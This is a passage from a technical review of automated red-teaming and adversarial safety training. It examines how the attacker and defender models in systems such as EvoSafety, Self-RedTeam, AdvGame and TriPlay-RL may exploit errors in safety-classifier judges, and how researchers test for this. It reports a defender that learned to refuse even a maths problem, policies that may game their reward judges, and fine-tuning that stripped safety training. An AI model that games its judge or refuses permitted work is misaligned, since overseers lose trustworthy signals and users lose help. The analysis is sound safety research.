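The reward formula scores the answer together with the original request, not with the attacker's prompt. This might be one reason it scored templates wrongly. If Qwen3Guard received that pair, it may have classified a cheerful numbered template next to a request for a social security number as compliance, even though the model that wrote the template would never have received that request.

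Zhang and colleagues dealt with the drift by adding a gate:

reward = score from Qwen3Guard if sim(prompt, request) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here sim measures how close two texts are in meaning, and τ is a threshold. Earlier methods compared the answer with the request, so they had to run the target model even on prompts that had drifted off topic. Comparing the prompt with the request avoids those runs, but it only works if prompts that stay on topic tend to produce answers that do too.

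The appendix gives a partial argument that it will. Let φ turn a text into a vector of length 1, so that the similarity of two texts is the inner product of their vectors. Write x for the request and p for the prompt. Suppose that the average vector of the answers to p is roughly Wφ(p) + b, for a fixed matrix W and vector b. The average similarity between answer and request is then roughly

⟨Wᵀφ(x), φ(p)⟩ + ⟨φ(x), b⟩

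while the similarity between prompt and request is ⟨φ(x), φ(p)⟩. Both are linear in φ(p), but they can rank prompts differently unless Wᵀφ(x) and φ(x) point the same way. The paper concedes that they need not, and relies on a measured correlation instead. Its approximation also holds only near prompts that preserve the request's intent, whereas the gate has to catch prompts that don't.

Even a perfect gate would fix only the reward, and not completely. A prompt that stays close to the request can still produce a harmless answer that looks like compliance, and if Qwen3Guard flags that answer, the attacker still gets the full reward.

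Giving controversial answers half a mark could also skew the attacker's training, even if the classifier makes no mistakes. A prompt that always produces a controversial answer averages 0.5, while one that produces an unsafe answer 40% of the time and a safe answer otherwise averages 0.4, so training would favour the first. The Qwen Team created the controversial label partly by training pairs of classifiers on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples and marking the items on which the two disagreed. The half mark therefore rewards the attacker for text near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where classifiers are most likely to disagree.

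### Did the gated attacker learn Qwen3Guard's mistakes?

To check for overfitting, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the answers as well. The table gives the average attack success rate over five target models. The last four attacks predate Qwen3Guard, so nobody could have trained them against it.

| Attack | Qwen3Guard | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 rate as a share of Qwen3Guard's |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSafety | 92.8% | 86.3% | 93% |
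| EvoSafety with attack techniques not used in training | 84.6% | 74.8% | 88% |
| X-Teaming | 80.1% | 71.9% | 90% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 27.5% | 21.6% | 79% |
| PAP | 58.1% | 37.9% | 65% |
| ActorAttack | 75.4% | 40.9% | 54% |

When the judge changes, the success rate of EvoSafety's attacker falls less than most others', whereas the rate of an attacker that had learned Qwen3Guard's particular mistakes should fall more. Part of the reason may be that both judges put its rate close to 100% on the easier targets. But even on GPT-5.1, its hardest target, its rate falls about as much as X-Teaming's, from 80.5% to 59.5% compared with 77.5% to 58.5%.

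This is moderately good evidence that the gated attacker did not depend on errors peculiar to Qwen3Guard. It may still have depended on errors that GPT-4.1 shares, since the audits above found that judges are often wrong together. Testing the ungated attacker, whose training went wrong, would have been more informative. If its success rate had collapsed under GPT-4.1, the appendix's explanation would look right.

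The two judges must have disagreed about at least a fifth of GPT-5.1's answers, so attack success rates against a current model can depend heavily on the choice of judge.

The same paper nearly gives an error rate on text from trained attackers, though for prompts rather than answers. Zhang and colleagues ran three safety classifiers on prompts that had successfully attacked one of three target models, and counted how many prompts each classifier labeled harmful. Jailbreak-R1 is also an attacker trained with reinforcement learning.

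| Classifier | Prompts from EvoSafety's attacker | Prompts from Jailbreak-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 99.6–99.9% | 61–87% |
| WildGuard | 98–99% | 62–86% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75–87% | 35–65% |

Nobody read these prompts to confirm that they were harmful. They count as harmful because the original request was harmful and the attack succeeded, so a classifier that passed a prompt with no harmful intent left would be scored as missing it. EvoSafety's gate keeps its prompts close to the request, which probably makes them easy to recognise. Its attacker's reward also depended on the answer, so it had no incentive to evade these classifiers.

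Misses at the rates seen for Jailbreak-R1 would matter in Liu and colleagues' system, because the defender's reward depends partly on the classifier's verdict on the prompt. Suppose again that both reward amounts are 1, and that the classifier labels a harmful prompt harmless. A refusal earns 1 for being harmless and loses 1 for refusing a prompt labeled harmless. A harmful answer loses 1 for the harm and earns 1 for complying with a prompt labeled harmless. Both total 0, so the defender has no incentive to refuse that prompt, even though the classifier judged both responses correctly.

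### Gibberish and the reward for novelty

An attacker that finds a few high-reward prompts tends to repeat them. The judge may score each one correctly, but the reward gives no credit for finding new prompts. Many training methods therefore add a bonus for prompts unlike earlier ones. This bonus can reward gibberish, because random characters are unlike almost anything the attacker has written before.

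Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RedRFT*, put five such methods into a common framework that treats gibberish as a separate cost. A hate-speech detector scores the target model's answer, and a second detector scores the attacker's prompt for gibberish. Training then tries to maximise

J_E + λ · J_I, subject to J_C ≤ τ

where J_E is the average toxicity score, J_I the average novelty bonus, λ its weight, J_C the average gibberish cost, and τ the most gibberish allowed. The framework enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, which works like a price on gibberish that goes up whenever the average exceeds the limit.

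The limit applies to an average, so some gibberish can survive. If a gibberish prompt counts as 1 and any other as 0, and τ is 0.1, a tenth of the prompts can be gibberish without exceeding the limit. EvoSafety's gate is stricter because any prompt that fails it gets no reward.

Zheng and colleagues also criticise earlier evaluations for including gibberish prompts in their toxicity and diversity results. They count a prompt as a success only if the answer's toxicity is above one threshold and the prompt's gibberish score is below another.

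This is mainly a problem of badly specified rewards, because a meaningless prompt can draw out a truly hateful answer, which a detector is correct to flag. Strange prompts may also lead to garbled answers that the hate-speech detector misjudges, but scoring the prompt for gibberish can't show whether they do. The gibberish detector is also a classifier, so adding it gives the attacker a second set of errors to find.

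In 2023, Ma and colleagues warned that an attacker with a fixed target might earn its reward with odd strings or ciphertext. They considered this a likely consequence of Goodhart's law and worried that such prompts do not resemble real conversations. If someone asks in cipher for bomb-making instructions and receives them, the answer is still harmful, and a judge that flags it is correct. Their warning is therefore about unnatural prompts, and does not address whether the judge will misclassify the responses.

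### A run in which the reward mostly worked

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, trained models to be harmful, to find out how easily someone could remove a model's safety training. The policy answered harmful questions, with no separate attacker, and received higher rewards for more harmful answers, much as in the simplified calculation in the theory section.

A classifier built on DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, supplied the reward by giving each answer a continuous harmfulness score. The training data were 4,000 unsafe questions, with four sampled answers to each. The KL penalty coefficient was only 0.001, so the policy was fairly free to move away from the starting model. Fewer than 100 steps overcame most of the models' safety training.

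Feng and colleagues measured the result with two other judges. BeaverDam-7B, a moderation model, labels each answer safe or unsafe. Llama 3.1 70B was prompted to score from 0 to 10 how useful an answer would be for the harmful purpose, with 0 for refusals, incoherent text and answers that only work in fiction. The StrongREJECT rows below refer to a set of 313 harmful requests published with the judge of that name.

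| Qwen2.5 7B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverDam, HarmBench requests judged unsafe | 7.8% | 45.0% |
| BeaverDam, StrongREJECT requests judged unsafe | 5.8% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, average score on HarmBench | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, average score on StrongREJECT | 1.5 | 9.1 |
| Correct answers to malicious specialist questions | 15.0% | 65.3% |
| Correct answers to school maths problems | 89.4% | 89.2% |

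The other two judges also scored the policy much higher, which suggests that it hadn't only learned to exploit its own classifier. The specialist questions are stronger evidence because they have right answers, which a model can't produce by exploiting a harm classifier. Feng and colleagues made these questions by rewording an existing test of hazardous knowledge as openly malicious requests. The reward evidently pushed the policy towards real harm. In the terms used by Rad and colleagues, r stayed above f.

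The classifier's task was easy, though, because the policy refused most requests at first. The attack's effect levelled off after about 80 steps, by which time the policy must have been refusing few requests. This run therefore provides little evidence about the harder stage of training that begins once refusals are rare.

The two evaluating judges also disagreed far more than the rising scores suggest. One judge gave the HarmBench answers an average of 9.0 out of 10, so at most 10% of them can have scored 0, yet BeaverDam labelled 55% safe. If both judges read the same answers, at least 45% were safe according to BeaverDam and a useful violation according to the other judge. The same calculation gives a disagreement of at least 12% on StrongREJECT's requests. Different policies may explain part of the disagreement on HarmBench, which includes, for example, requests to reproduce copyrighted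 text that a moderation model might not count as unsafe.

Feng and colleagues collected human labels for 480 model outputs to choose an evaluator. BeaverDam came closest to the labels when it read the answer without the question. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged many safe answers, as it did on attack outputs in the benchmark tests above. The comparison covered only those two models, not the DeBERTa classifier that supplied the reward. Only that classifier's errors could have shaped the policy, but it has no published error rate on the policy's text.

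The paper mainly proposes a defence that prepares a model so that harmful training will damage its abilities. In another experiment, the simulated attacker tried to get round this defence by adding a reward for unpredictable text. The reward made the model drift towards nonsense, and BeaverDam flagged fewer than 2% of its answers. This low rate fits the earlier sign that complete nonsense is rarely flagged as harmful.

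### Defenders that refuse everything

The best-documented failure on the defender's side is a blanket refusal. Zhang and colleagues first trained their defence model only on harmful requests, rewarding it for answers that Qwen3Guard judged safe. The model learned to write a warning for every input. Given a school maths problem about children following an ice cream truck, it warned that the prompt was using a hypothetical scenario to get past safety filters. Llama 3.1 70B then refused to solve the problem, although it got the right answer without the warning.

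A model can learn to refuse everything even if all of Qwen3Guard's verdicts are correct, because refusing is safe whether the request is a maths problem or something harmful. The training data contained no prompts for which a refusal would count as wrong, so refusing everything was the best policy available.

The revised reward adds harmless questions with known answers:

- for a harmful request: 1 if the answer is judged safe, 0.5 if controversial, 0 if unsafe
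- for a harmless question: 0.8 + 0.2 · max(0, 1 − length/maximum length) if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong

The length term gives short answers a slightly higher reward. It is included because the model learns from differences in reward between several attempts at the same question, and learns nothing if they all earn the same one.

On harmful requests alone, a defender that refuses everything would get an average reward of 1. One that answers 90% of them safely would get 0.9 if the rest of its answers are unsafe, so refusing everything would be the better strategy. With equal numbers of harmful requests and harmless questions, the first defender would average 0.5. The second would average about 0.88 if it also answers 95% of the harmless questions correctly, with an average reward of 0.9 per correct answer.

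This correction is also incomplete. The harmless questions in training are all maths problems, and the usefulness tests contain only maths problems and general-knowledge exam questions. A defender could do well on all of these and still refuse anything that sounds suspicious, such as a request for a program that reads public government files. The classifier would again correctly label each refusal as safe.

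The defence results also depend on the judge that supplied the reward. EvoSafety's defender reduced the average attack success rate to 11.6%, compared with 19.9% for the best rival. Qwen3Guard was the judge in both training and evaluation. The test used attacks that had already succeeded against the undefended model. If Qwen3Guard had wrongly flagged a harmless answer, the attack that produced it could enter the test, and the defender would get credit for stopping it.

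The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* says that when a defender was trained with Qwen3Guard's verdicts as feedback, its safety rose substantially and its overall helpfulness held up. The preserved helpfulness is good evidence that the defender did not learn to refuse everything, but weaker evidence that the verdicts stayed accurate. A defender that had learned to write kinds of harmful answers that the classifier misses would also look safer and helpful, at least to a judge that misses the same kinds.

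### Which failures get noticed

Most of these reports describe a badly specified reward, and only EvoSafety claims a classifier error, in its appendix. The reports don't show that classifier errors are rare in training, because such errors can be harder to notice. Anyone who glances at a few outputs will notice gibberish or a refused maths problem. A fluent answer that promises a plan but never delivers one looks like a success until somebody reads it closely, and spotting a deliberate flaw in a chemical recipe may take an expert.

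Authors also choose what to report. The accounts of an attacker's drift and a defender's blanket refusals both appear in a paper that offers a remedy for each, and describing the failures helps justify the remedies. A team that sees a similar failure but has no remedy has little reason to write about it, and a team that doesn't look for such failures is unlikely to find any. The number of published cases is therefore not a measure of how often models learn to exploit a judge during training.

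A paper that shows one striking answer that the classifier misjudged, without reporting how many answers its authors read or how they chose that one, gives no basis for estimating the error rate. Even a small random sample gives only a rough estimate. If someone reads 20 highly rewarded answers chosen at random and finds one that the classifier misjudged, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, with 95% confidence. If they find none, it could still be as high as 14%.

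False negatives are the errors researchers are least likely to notice. Researchers who suspect an attacker of reward hacking will look at the answers that earned it the most reward, all of which the judge flagged. To find harmful answers that the judge missed, they have to read the ones it labeled safe. As the defender improves, almost all of those are safe, so they may have to read hundreds to find one miss.

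## Training experiments that change the judge

A training run with a single judge can't show how much of a defender's improvement is specific to that judge. Researchers can learn more by changing only the judge. They can train or test with a different judge, change how the judge reads the answers, or retrain it on the text the attacker and defender are writing.

In most runs of Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues' self-play system, the reward is based on WildGuard's classifications. The paper includes a theorem about the defender's safety and several tests meant to show that the gains don't depend on WildGuard.

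### A guarantee about verdicts

The theorem concerns an idealised version of the game. The attacker chooses a prompt x, the defender writes an answer y, and a reward model returns R(x, y), which is -1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. The defender wants a high R and the attacker wants a low one. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its own strategy alone. According to the theorem, a defender at equilibrium scores at least 0 on every possible prompt. The proof has three steps:

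1. Suppose the defender's answer to some prompt x₀ scores -1.
2. An attacker could send x₀ every time and hold the average reward at -1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the average at equilibrium is also -1.
3. A defender that refuses everything never scores below 0. The defender could therefore do better by switching to that strategy, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

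All three steps concern only R, not whether an answer is harmful. The theorem would still hold if the reward model were a crude filter that returned -1 for any answer containing the word "bomb" and 0 for everything else. The defender at equilibrium would never write the word, but it might still explain how to build a bomb. With WildGuard as the judge, the theorem guarantees only answers that WildGuard classifies as safe.

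The last step also assumes that the reward model never gives a refusal a negative score. WildGuard's input includes the prompt as well as the answer, so a prompt that led it to label even refusals as harmful would invalidate the proof.

The reward in the actual training run fits the theorem less well because it includes a refusal term. With both reward amounts at 1, a harmful answer to a prompt that WildGuard labels harmless earns a total reward of 0, as in the earlier example. That answer counts as safe under the theorem, even though WildGuard labelled it harmful. It would no longer count as safe if the harm amount were higher than the refusal amount.

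Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. Their results suggest that it didn't. During training, the share of harmless answers to the model's own attacks levelled off near 100%. But the trained Qwen2.5 7B defender still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a public collection of plain and disguised requests, down from 86.4% before training. An attacker that sent those prompts would have done far better than the trained one, so the two roles were not at equilibrium even by the classifier's verdicts.

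### How far the text moved

The attacks became less like the starting model's own writing. Liu and colleagues measured their perplexity under the attacker's starting model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its tendency to refuse removed. Attacks from the full system had a perplexity of 24.74, compared with a baseline of 8.62. In the main text, the baseline is described as an attacker trained against a fixed defender, but in the appendix table it is listed as the untrained model. The table is more likely to be right, since its other columns also report differences from the untrained model.

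A rise in perplexity from 8.62 to 24.74 means the starting model assigns each token about a third as much probability, on a geometric average. This is good evidence that the prompts changed, but it doesn't show that they became less like WildGuard's training data. That data includes disguised requests that combine several tricks from real users' conversations, and an ordinary chat model would probably assign those low probability too.

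A second measurement suggests that the attackers used familiar tactics. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each of two attackers into 35 tactics that an earlier project, with some of the same researchers, had collected from users' conversations with chatbots.

| Main tactic | Attacker trained with a learning defender | Attacker trained against a fixed defender |
|---|---|---|
| Playing the request down | 29.8% | under 5% |
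| Placing it in a detailed context | 27.6% | 86.3% |
| Implying the harm | 24.4% | 4.0% |
| Giving it a moral purpose | 10.7% | under 5% |
| Code words or pseudonyms | 6.7% | 3.6% |

The wider spread only shows how attacks are distributed over known tactics, because GPT-4o had to choose from a fixed list of 35 and could not report a new one. It therefore cannot confirm that the attacker discovered "genuinely novel" strategies, although the paper says it does. WildGuard's developers drew on the same kind of source, so these prompts may resemble its training data even if their wording is unusual.

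The Llama runs probably gave WildGuard text unlike its training data. The attacker and defender share one set of weights, and the attacker sometimes picked up the defender's caution. In a sample of 4,527 attacks from the Llama 3.1 8B runs, 25.3% were refusals to write an attack, compared with about 0.1% or lower for the Qwen models. In one case, the seed was a harmless history question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge, and the attacker replied that it could not give a historically inaccurate response. The defender then received that reply as though a user had sent it, and WildGuard had to judge the exchange. Conversations that open with a refusal from the user are probably rare in most training sets.

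All of these measurements cover only prompts. WildGuard was least reliable at judging whether answers were harmful, and Liu and colleagues don't measure how far the defender's answers moved from the answers in its training set.

The runs were also short, at 200 steps each. Each used about 26,000 seed requests, half of which went to the defender unchanged. The KL penalty was weak (β = 0.01). By the formula for the optimal policy, a reward difference of 1 would eventually multiply the odds between two texts by e^100, so the model stayed near its starting point mostly because the updates were few and small. Even if WildGuard was still accurate at step 200, it might not be at step 2,000.

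### Testing the gains with other judges

Liu and colleagues give three arguments that their defender did more than learn WildGuard's mistakes. The most persuasive comes from a run that used Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard as the training judge. When WildGuard scored both defenders, the one trained with Qwen3Guard did better on 8 of 11 measures. On the adversarial prompts in WildGuard's test set, for example, WildGuard judged 15.6% of that defender's answers harmful, compared with 17.9% for the defender trained with WildGuard and 30.3% for the original model. A defender that depended on WildGuard's mistakes should have had an advantage when WildGuard did the scoring.

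That advantage may have existed and been too small to notice. Write G(i, j) for the improvement that judge j measures in a defender trained with judge i. It has two parts,

G(i, j) = T(i) + B(i, j)

where T(i) is the true improvement and B(i, j) is the part that judge j reports only because of its own errors. With W for WildGuard and Q for Qwen3Guard, the experiment shows that G(Q, W) is larger than G(W, W). Qwen3Guard is the newer and stronger classifier, so T(Q) may simply be larger than T(W), and this could conceal a positive B(W, W). Suppose the true rate of harmful answers was 21% for the defender trained with WildGuard, which missed about three points of it, and 15.6% for the other defender. The published numbers would be exactly the same.

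A fuller comparison would have both classifiers score both defenders:

[G(W, W) − G(W, Q)] − [G(Q, W) − G(Q, Q)]

The true improvements cancel, leaving the advantage each defender has with its own training judge. This comparison needs no further training, only a second set of verdicts on existing answers. But any error the two classifiers share also cancels, so the result could be zero even if both defenders had learned to exploit that error.

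The defender trained with Qwen3Guard was also slightly worse on both measures of willingness to answer harmless requests. It complied with 94.9% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of needless refusals, compared with 96.0% for the other defender. Part of its lower harm rate may come from refusing a little more often. Refusals are easy to judge, so this would be a real reduction in harm, though not quite the improvement the team wanted.

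The next argument is based on tests that used different judges at test time. The team attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 defender with PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, and X-Teaming spreads a request over several turns of conversation. The HarmBench classifier scored the answers to PAIR and AutoDAN, and GPT-4o scored the answers to X-Teaming. The attack success rate fell in all nine combinations of defender size and attack, by an average of 31%.

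The drop was smallest for X-Teaming, where GPT-4o was the judge. It averaged 17%, compared with 47% for PAIR and 30% for AutoDAN. The attacks differ as well as the judges, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o was stricter with the defender. X-Teaming also used only 50 behaviours. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the fall from 88% to 80% is a difference of four behaviours and could easily be chance, though the combined fall for the three models, from 126 successes in 150 to 104, probably isn't.

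The paper describes these judges as entirely separate from WildGuard. They are separate models, but GPT-4 produced most of the labels used to train both WildGuard and the HarmBench classifier, and GPT-4o is GPT-4's successor. All three could therefore miss a type of harm that GPT-4 tends to miss. Human audits have found that even judges with less in common are often wrong on the same cases. Qwen3Guard was trained on the votes of Qwen models, so it is the more independent check in this respect.

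The third argument, that four benchmarks (XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench) come with their own labels and need no safety classifier, seems mistaken. Those labels mark whether each prompt is harmful and were written before the defender answered, so something still has to decide whether an answer is harmful or a refusal. The paper's appendix describes sending answers to a classifier for this, and the same four benchmarks appear in the Qwen3Guard argument among those that WildGuard scored. The Llama 3.1 8B defender's safe-answer rate on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%, although the paper claims an improvement on all four benchmarks.

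According to the appendix, the model could write up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning and answer in these benchmark tests, but the classifier received only the first 512 tokens of the answer. A harmful passage that started later would count as safe even with a different classifier as the judge.

So the gains on benchmark prompts are unlikely to come mainly from errors specific to WildGuard. The evidence against errors shared by several judges is much weaker. The evidence also covers only the finished defender, where the concern is false negatives. False positives that rewarded the attacker during training would have different effects, such as wasted training steps or a defender that refuses too much, and none of the three arguments addresses those effects.

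### The same defender under GPT-4o

Paulus and colleagues unintentionally ran another test when they used Self-RedTeam as a baseline for their own system, AdvGame, and scored the released Qwen2.5 7B defender with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after Self-RedTeam training.

| Adversarial prompts | Self-RedTeam paper | Reduction | GPT-4o | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
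| HarmBench | 27.8 → 16.1 | 42% | 31.6 → 16.8 | 47% |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 | 43% | 69.6 → 41.1 | 41% |
| WildGuard's test set | 30.3 → 17.9 | 41% | 38.6 → 22.0 | 43% |
| DAN | 39.0 → 22.2 | 43% | 36.3 → 36.3 | none |

On three of the four sets, the proportional reduction is almost the same under GPT-4o, even where the two sources' figures for the original model differ by as much as 17 points. This supports Liu and colleagues more strongly than most of their own evidence does, because another team chose the judge and ran the test.

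DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a set of prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character with no rules. GPT-4o's judgments showed no improvement on these prompts. The published percentages, as rounded, are consistent with a set of 300 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about five points. If the reduction had matched the other three, the figure after training would have been about 21%, so chance is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

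The two papers may not have tested the same thing, so the DAN results don't establish that WildGuard was fooled. Liu and colleagues trained several variants of each model, with and without private reasoning and with and without extra training on ordinary conversations, and repeated some runs. Paulus and colleagues say they used a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) from the original team, but not which one. They also changed the scoring rule in the evaluation software so that the judge assessed harmfulness instead of refusal. A character's reply can be harmless without being a refusal, or can start with a refusal and then comply, so this change could matter more for DAN than for the other sets.

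The two papers' results differ widely even for the original, publicly available Qwen2.5 7B model, where neither the checkpoint nor the training can be the cause. Both teams attacked this model with PAIR, using HarmBench's version, but one paper reports a success rate of 30.5% and the other 45.0%. After Self-RedTeam training, the rate fell by 39% in the first paper and by 17% in the second. Differences in set-up can evidently produce gaps as large as the one on DAN.

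There is still some reason to suspect the judge. The two papers report similar figures for the original model's answers to DAN, 39.0% and 36.3%, and diverge only after training. If both teams scored similar answers from the same checkpoint, GPT-4o must have classified at least 14% of the answers as harmful that the original scoring let through. An answer in the voice of a character is also a little like a story, and in tests by Eiras and colleagues, WildGuard missed more harmful answers when they were rewritten as stories.

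The Llama results are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Paulus and colleagues trained their own Self-RedTeam defender from Llama 3.1 8B. With GPT-4o as the judge, the reduction on DAN was 34%, compared with 56% in the original paper, and the reductions on the other three sets were similar or larger. But their defender clearly differed from the original, complying with only 72.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless adversarial prompts, while the original paper reports 93.6%.

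To settle the question, someone would need to generate answers to the DAN prompts from one named checkpoint, score them with both judges, and have people read the answers the judges disagree on. If the set does have 300 prompts, this would take perhaps a day.

### Scoring answers singly or in pairs

AdvGame trains separate attacker and defender models. Its judge is a general chat model that follows written instructions, not a fine-tuned safety classifier. In the Qwen experiments, the judge was Qwen2.5 32B. The defender writes two answers to each attack, and the judge's scores determine which one is preferred. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

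Paulus and colleagues tested how much it matters that the judge reads the two answers side by side, as it does in the standard version. In the alternative, it scores each answer separately, and the higher score wins. Both versions use the same learning rule, so any difference in results should come mostly from the change in the judge.

When GPT-4o scored the finished defenders, the one trained on separate scores did considerably worse. In that run, both attacker and defender had earned higher validation rewards, but Paulus and colleagues call this apparent improvement misleading because each run's rewards came from its own version of the judge. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on three sets of adversarial prompts, and the score on Arena-Hard, a test of general usefulness.

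| Qwen2.5 7B defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 55.5 |
| Standard AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| Judge scores answers separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack better | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
| Current models write the training text | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |

How the judge read the answers mattered more than whether the attacker improved. Paulus and colleagues conclude that separate scoring makes reward hacking easier, but they don't claim this always holds, and they suggest a better reward model might reduce the problem.

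Reward hacking could plausibly explain these results, but so could a weaker training signal. When a judge scores answers separately on a scale from 0 to 10, many pairs will tie or differ only by noise. A defender trained on such comparisons would learn the right behavior more slowly. The defender trained on separate scores achieved 65% of the standard version's improvement on HarmBench, 64% on WildJailbreak and 60% on DAN. Slower learning should produce similar shortfalls across test sets, as seen here, whereas a particular exploit might do more damage on some sets than on others.

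The last row of the table is another reason not to treat a high harm rate at the end of training as a reliable sign that the defender exploited its judge. In standard AdvGame, a slowly changing average of recent models writes the prompts and answers used for training. When the current models wrote them instead, the finished defender did worse on all three sets than the one trained with separate scoring, although the judge was unchanged.

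If the defender was exploiting the judge, the training reward should keep rising after the harm rate measured by GPT-4o has stopped falling or begun to rise. If the signal was only weak, the reward and the harm rate should improve together, but more slowly. Telling these explanations apart would require GPT-4o's verdicts on answers from several points in each run, but the paper compares only the finished defenders.

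Changing the size of the judge also makes the rewards hard to interpret. Rewards were higher with a 7-billion-parameter judge than with the 32-billion-parameter one, and Paulus and colleagues suggest that this may indicate a greater risk of reward hacking. That would fit Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that smaller reward models are easier to overoptimise. But a smaller judge may also just give higher scores to the same text, and we can't tell from the rewards alone which explanation is right.

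Apart from any errors the judge makes, its instructions are a problem because they reward deflection, meaning an answer that engages with the user but steers away from what the request was after. A plain refusal earns 3 to 5 points, while a fairly good deflection that leaks "minor operational details" earns 6 or 7, and an excellent deflection earns 8 to 10. In one worked example, a vague answer to a request for a chocolate cake recipe should get about 6 even though it mentions an oven temperature.

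A defender can therefore win a comparison by leaking a little information about a harmful request instead of refusing it. On the human grading scale described earlier, such an answer is close to the boundary between indirect refusal and partial compliance, where both judges and people have the most trouble. GPT-4o then had to classify these answers as one or the other. Both versions of the judge use the same instructions, so the instructions don't explain the difference between the two runs. But they make the absolute harm rates harder to interpret, because the defender has learned to write the kind of text on which GPT-4o is likely to be least reliable.

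These figures don't apply directly to WildGuard or the HarmBench classifier. Both judge one answer at a time, which resembles separate scoring, but they were trained for that task. They also return yes/no verdicts, so most pairs of answers would tie. A trainer could compare the classifier's probabilities instead, but this would help only if the more harmful answer usually gets the higher probability. The evidence on that is discouraging for answers that sound equally compliant.

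In a version of AdvGame that learns directly from numerical scores, judging answers in pairs instead of scoring them separately again made the defender safer but noticeably less useful. The team kept separate scoring for that version's main results.

### Retraining the judge on policy text

If classifiers fail because policy text drifts from their training data, developers could keep adding policy text to that data. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this by training the judge, called the evaluator, along with the attacker and defender. It trains the attacker, then the defender, then the evaluator, and repeats the cycle. All three start from Qwen3 models with 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. An earlier system, DuoGuard, which Liu and colleagues cite, trains a safety classifier together with an attack generator.

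The evaluator sorts each answer into one of three classes, which set the defender's reward:

- unsafe: -1
- a simple refusal: 0
- safe and helpful: 1

The evaluator trains on the attacker's prompts and the answers given by the main defender and by other models that the attacker also targets. Models label this text instead of people. Several safety models vote on whether each answer is safe, and other models then separate plain refusals from useful guidance. The evaluator learns to predict the resulting labels.

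This retraining should help most with kinds of text that are new to the evaluator. For example, if the evaluator misclassifies a new style of refusal as compliance, the voting models can correct it at the next update, unless they make the same error.

Several models deciding by majority vote will sometimes be fooled too. Suppose three models each mislabel 10% of answers. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8% of answers. If instead half of each model's errors fall on the same 5% of answers, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong on 5.8%, and nearly nine in ten of those errors are on the answers that mislead all three models.

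The evaluator learns these shared errors as though they were correct. Retraining removes the mistakes that only the evaluator makes, so the mistakes that still earn reward are increasingly the shared ones. Reinforcement learning can then move the policies towards text that misleads all the voters. The vote would become less accurate on the policies' text, but the evaluator's agreement with the vote would stay high, so a developer who monitored only that agreement would not notice the drop in accuracy.

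The three-way reward gives the defender an especially strong incentive to exploit one of these errors. A harmful answer that the evaluator mistakes for safe and helpful earns 1, while a refusal earns 0. This difference is the margin γ from the theory of selection, and it can make even a rare error dominate the defender's output. The defender can also earn 1 by giving safe guidance, which weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

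The evaluator also stays fixed while the attacker and defender train, because only one of the three changes at a time. Each round of attacker training lasts 200 steps, the length of an entire Self-RedTeam run. In the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a policy needed only about 50 steps to drive a flawed checker's false-positive rate close to 1. Step counts aren't strictly comparable between systems, but a round is probably long enough for a policy to find and exploit an error in the evaluator before the next correction.

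The attacker also improved when an outside judge scored its attacks. Tan and colleagues had successive versions of the attacker disguise 1,125 plain attack requests, and used GPT-5.2 to decide which attacks succeeded. After 16 rounds, the success rate of the 14-billion-parameter attacker had risen from 22% to 68% against Qwen3 8B, from 13% to 32% against a reasoning model from DeepSeek, and from 60% to 90% against a Llama-based model from NVIDIA. An attacker that had mainly learned the training evaluator's mistakes would not have improved this much under GPT-5.2. However, the attacker could still have learned mistakes that GPT-5.2 makes too.

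For the evaluator itself, Tan and colleagues report that accuracy rose steadily on a set of 3,000 labelled answers. They built the set in four stages:

1. They took prompts from four public benchmarks, including JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak.
2. They had Qwen3 8B answer, using a template that asked for an unsafe answer, a refusal, or safe guidance.
3. A second automated system labelled each answer, and the team kept only those whose label matched the type the template had asked for.
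4. The remaining items went through what the paper calls expert verification. Elsewhere it uses "expert" for the voting models, so these experts may not have been people.

By this description, the test prompts come from public benchmarks, and the answers come from an ordinary Qwen3 8B model, which is the starting point for one of the defenders. The test set contains no late-training text from the trained attacker or defender, so it tests the evaluator on text closer to what it would have judged before training began.

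The matching rule also makes the set easier. If the template calls for a refusal and the model partly complies, the second label probably won't match and the rule removes the item. Suppose 20% of answers are ambiguous, and the evaluator is right on 60% of those and 97% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 90%. If the rule removes three-quarters of the ambiguous answers, accuracy rises to about 95% without any change in the evaluator. A filter in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues had the opposite effect because it removed the easy answers and kept the hard ones.

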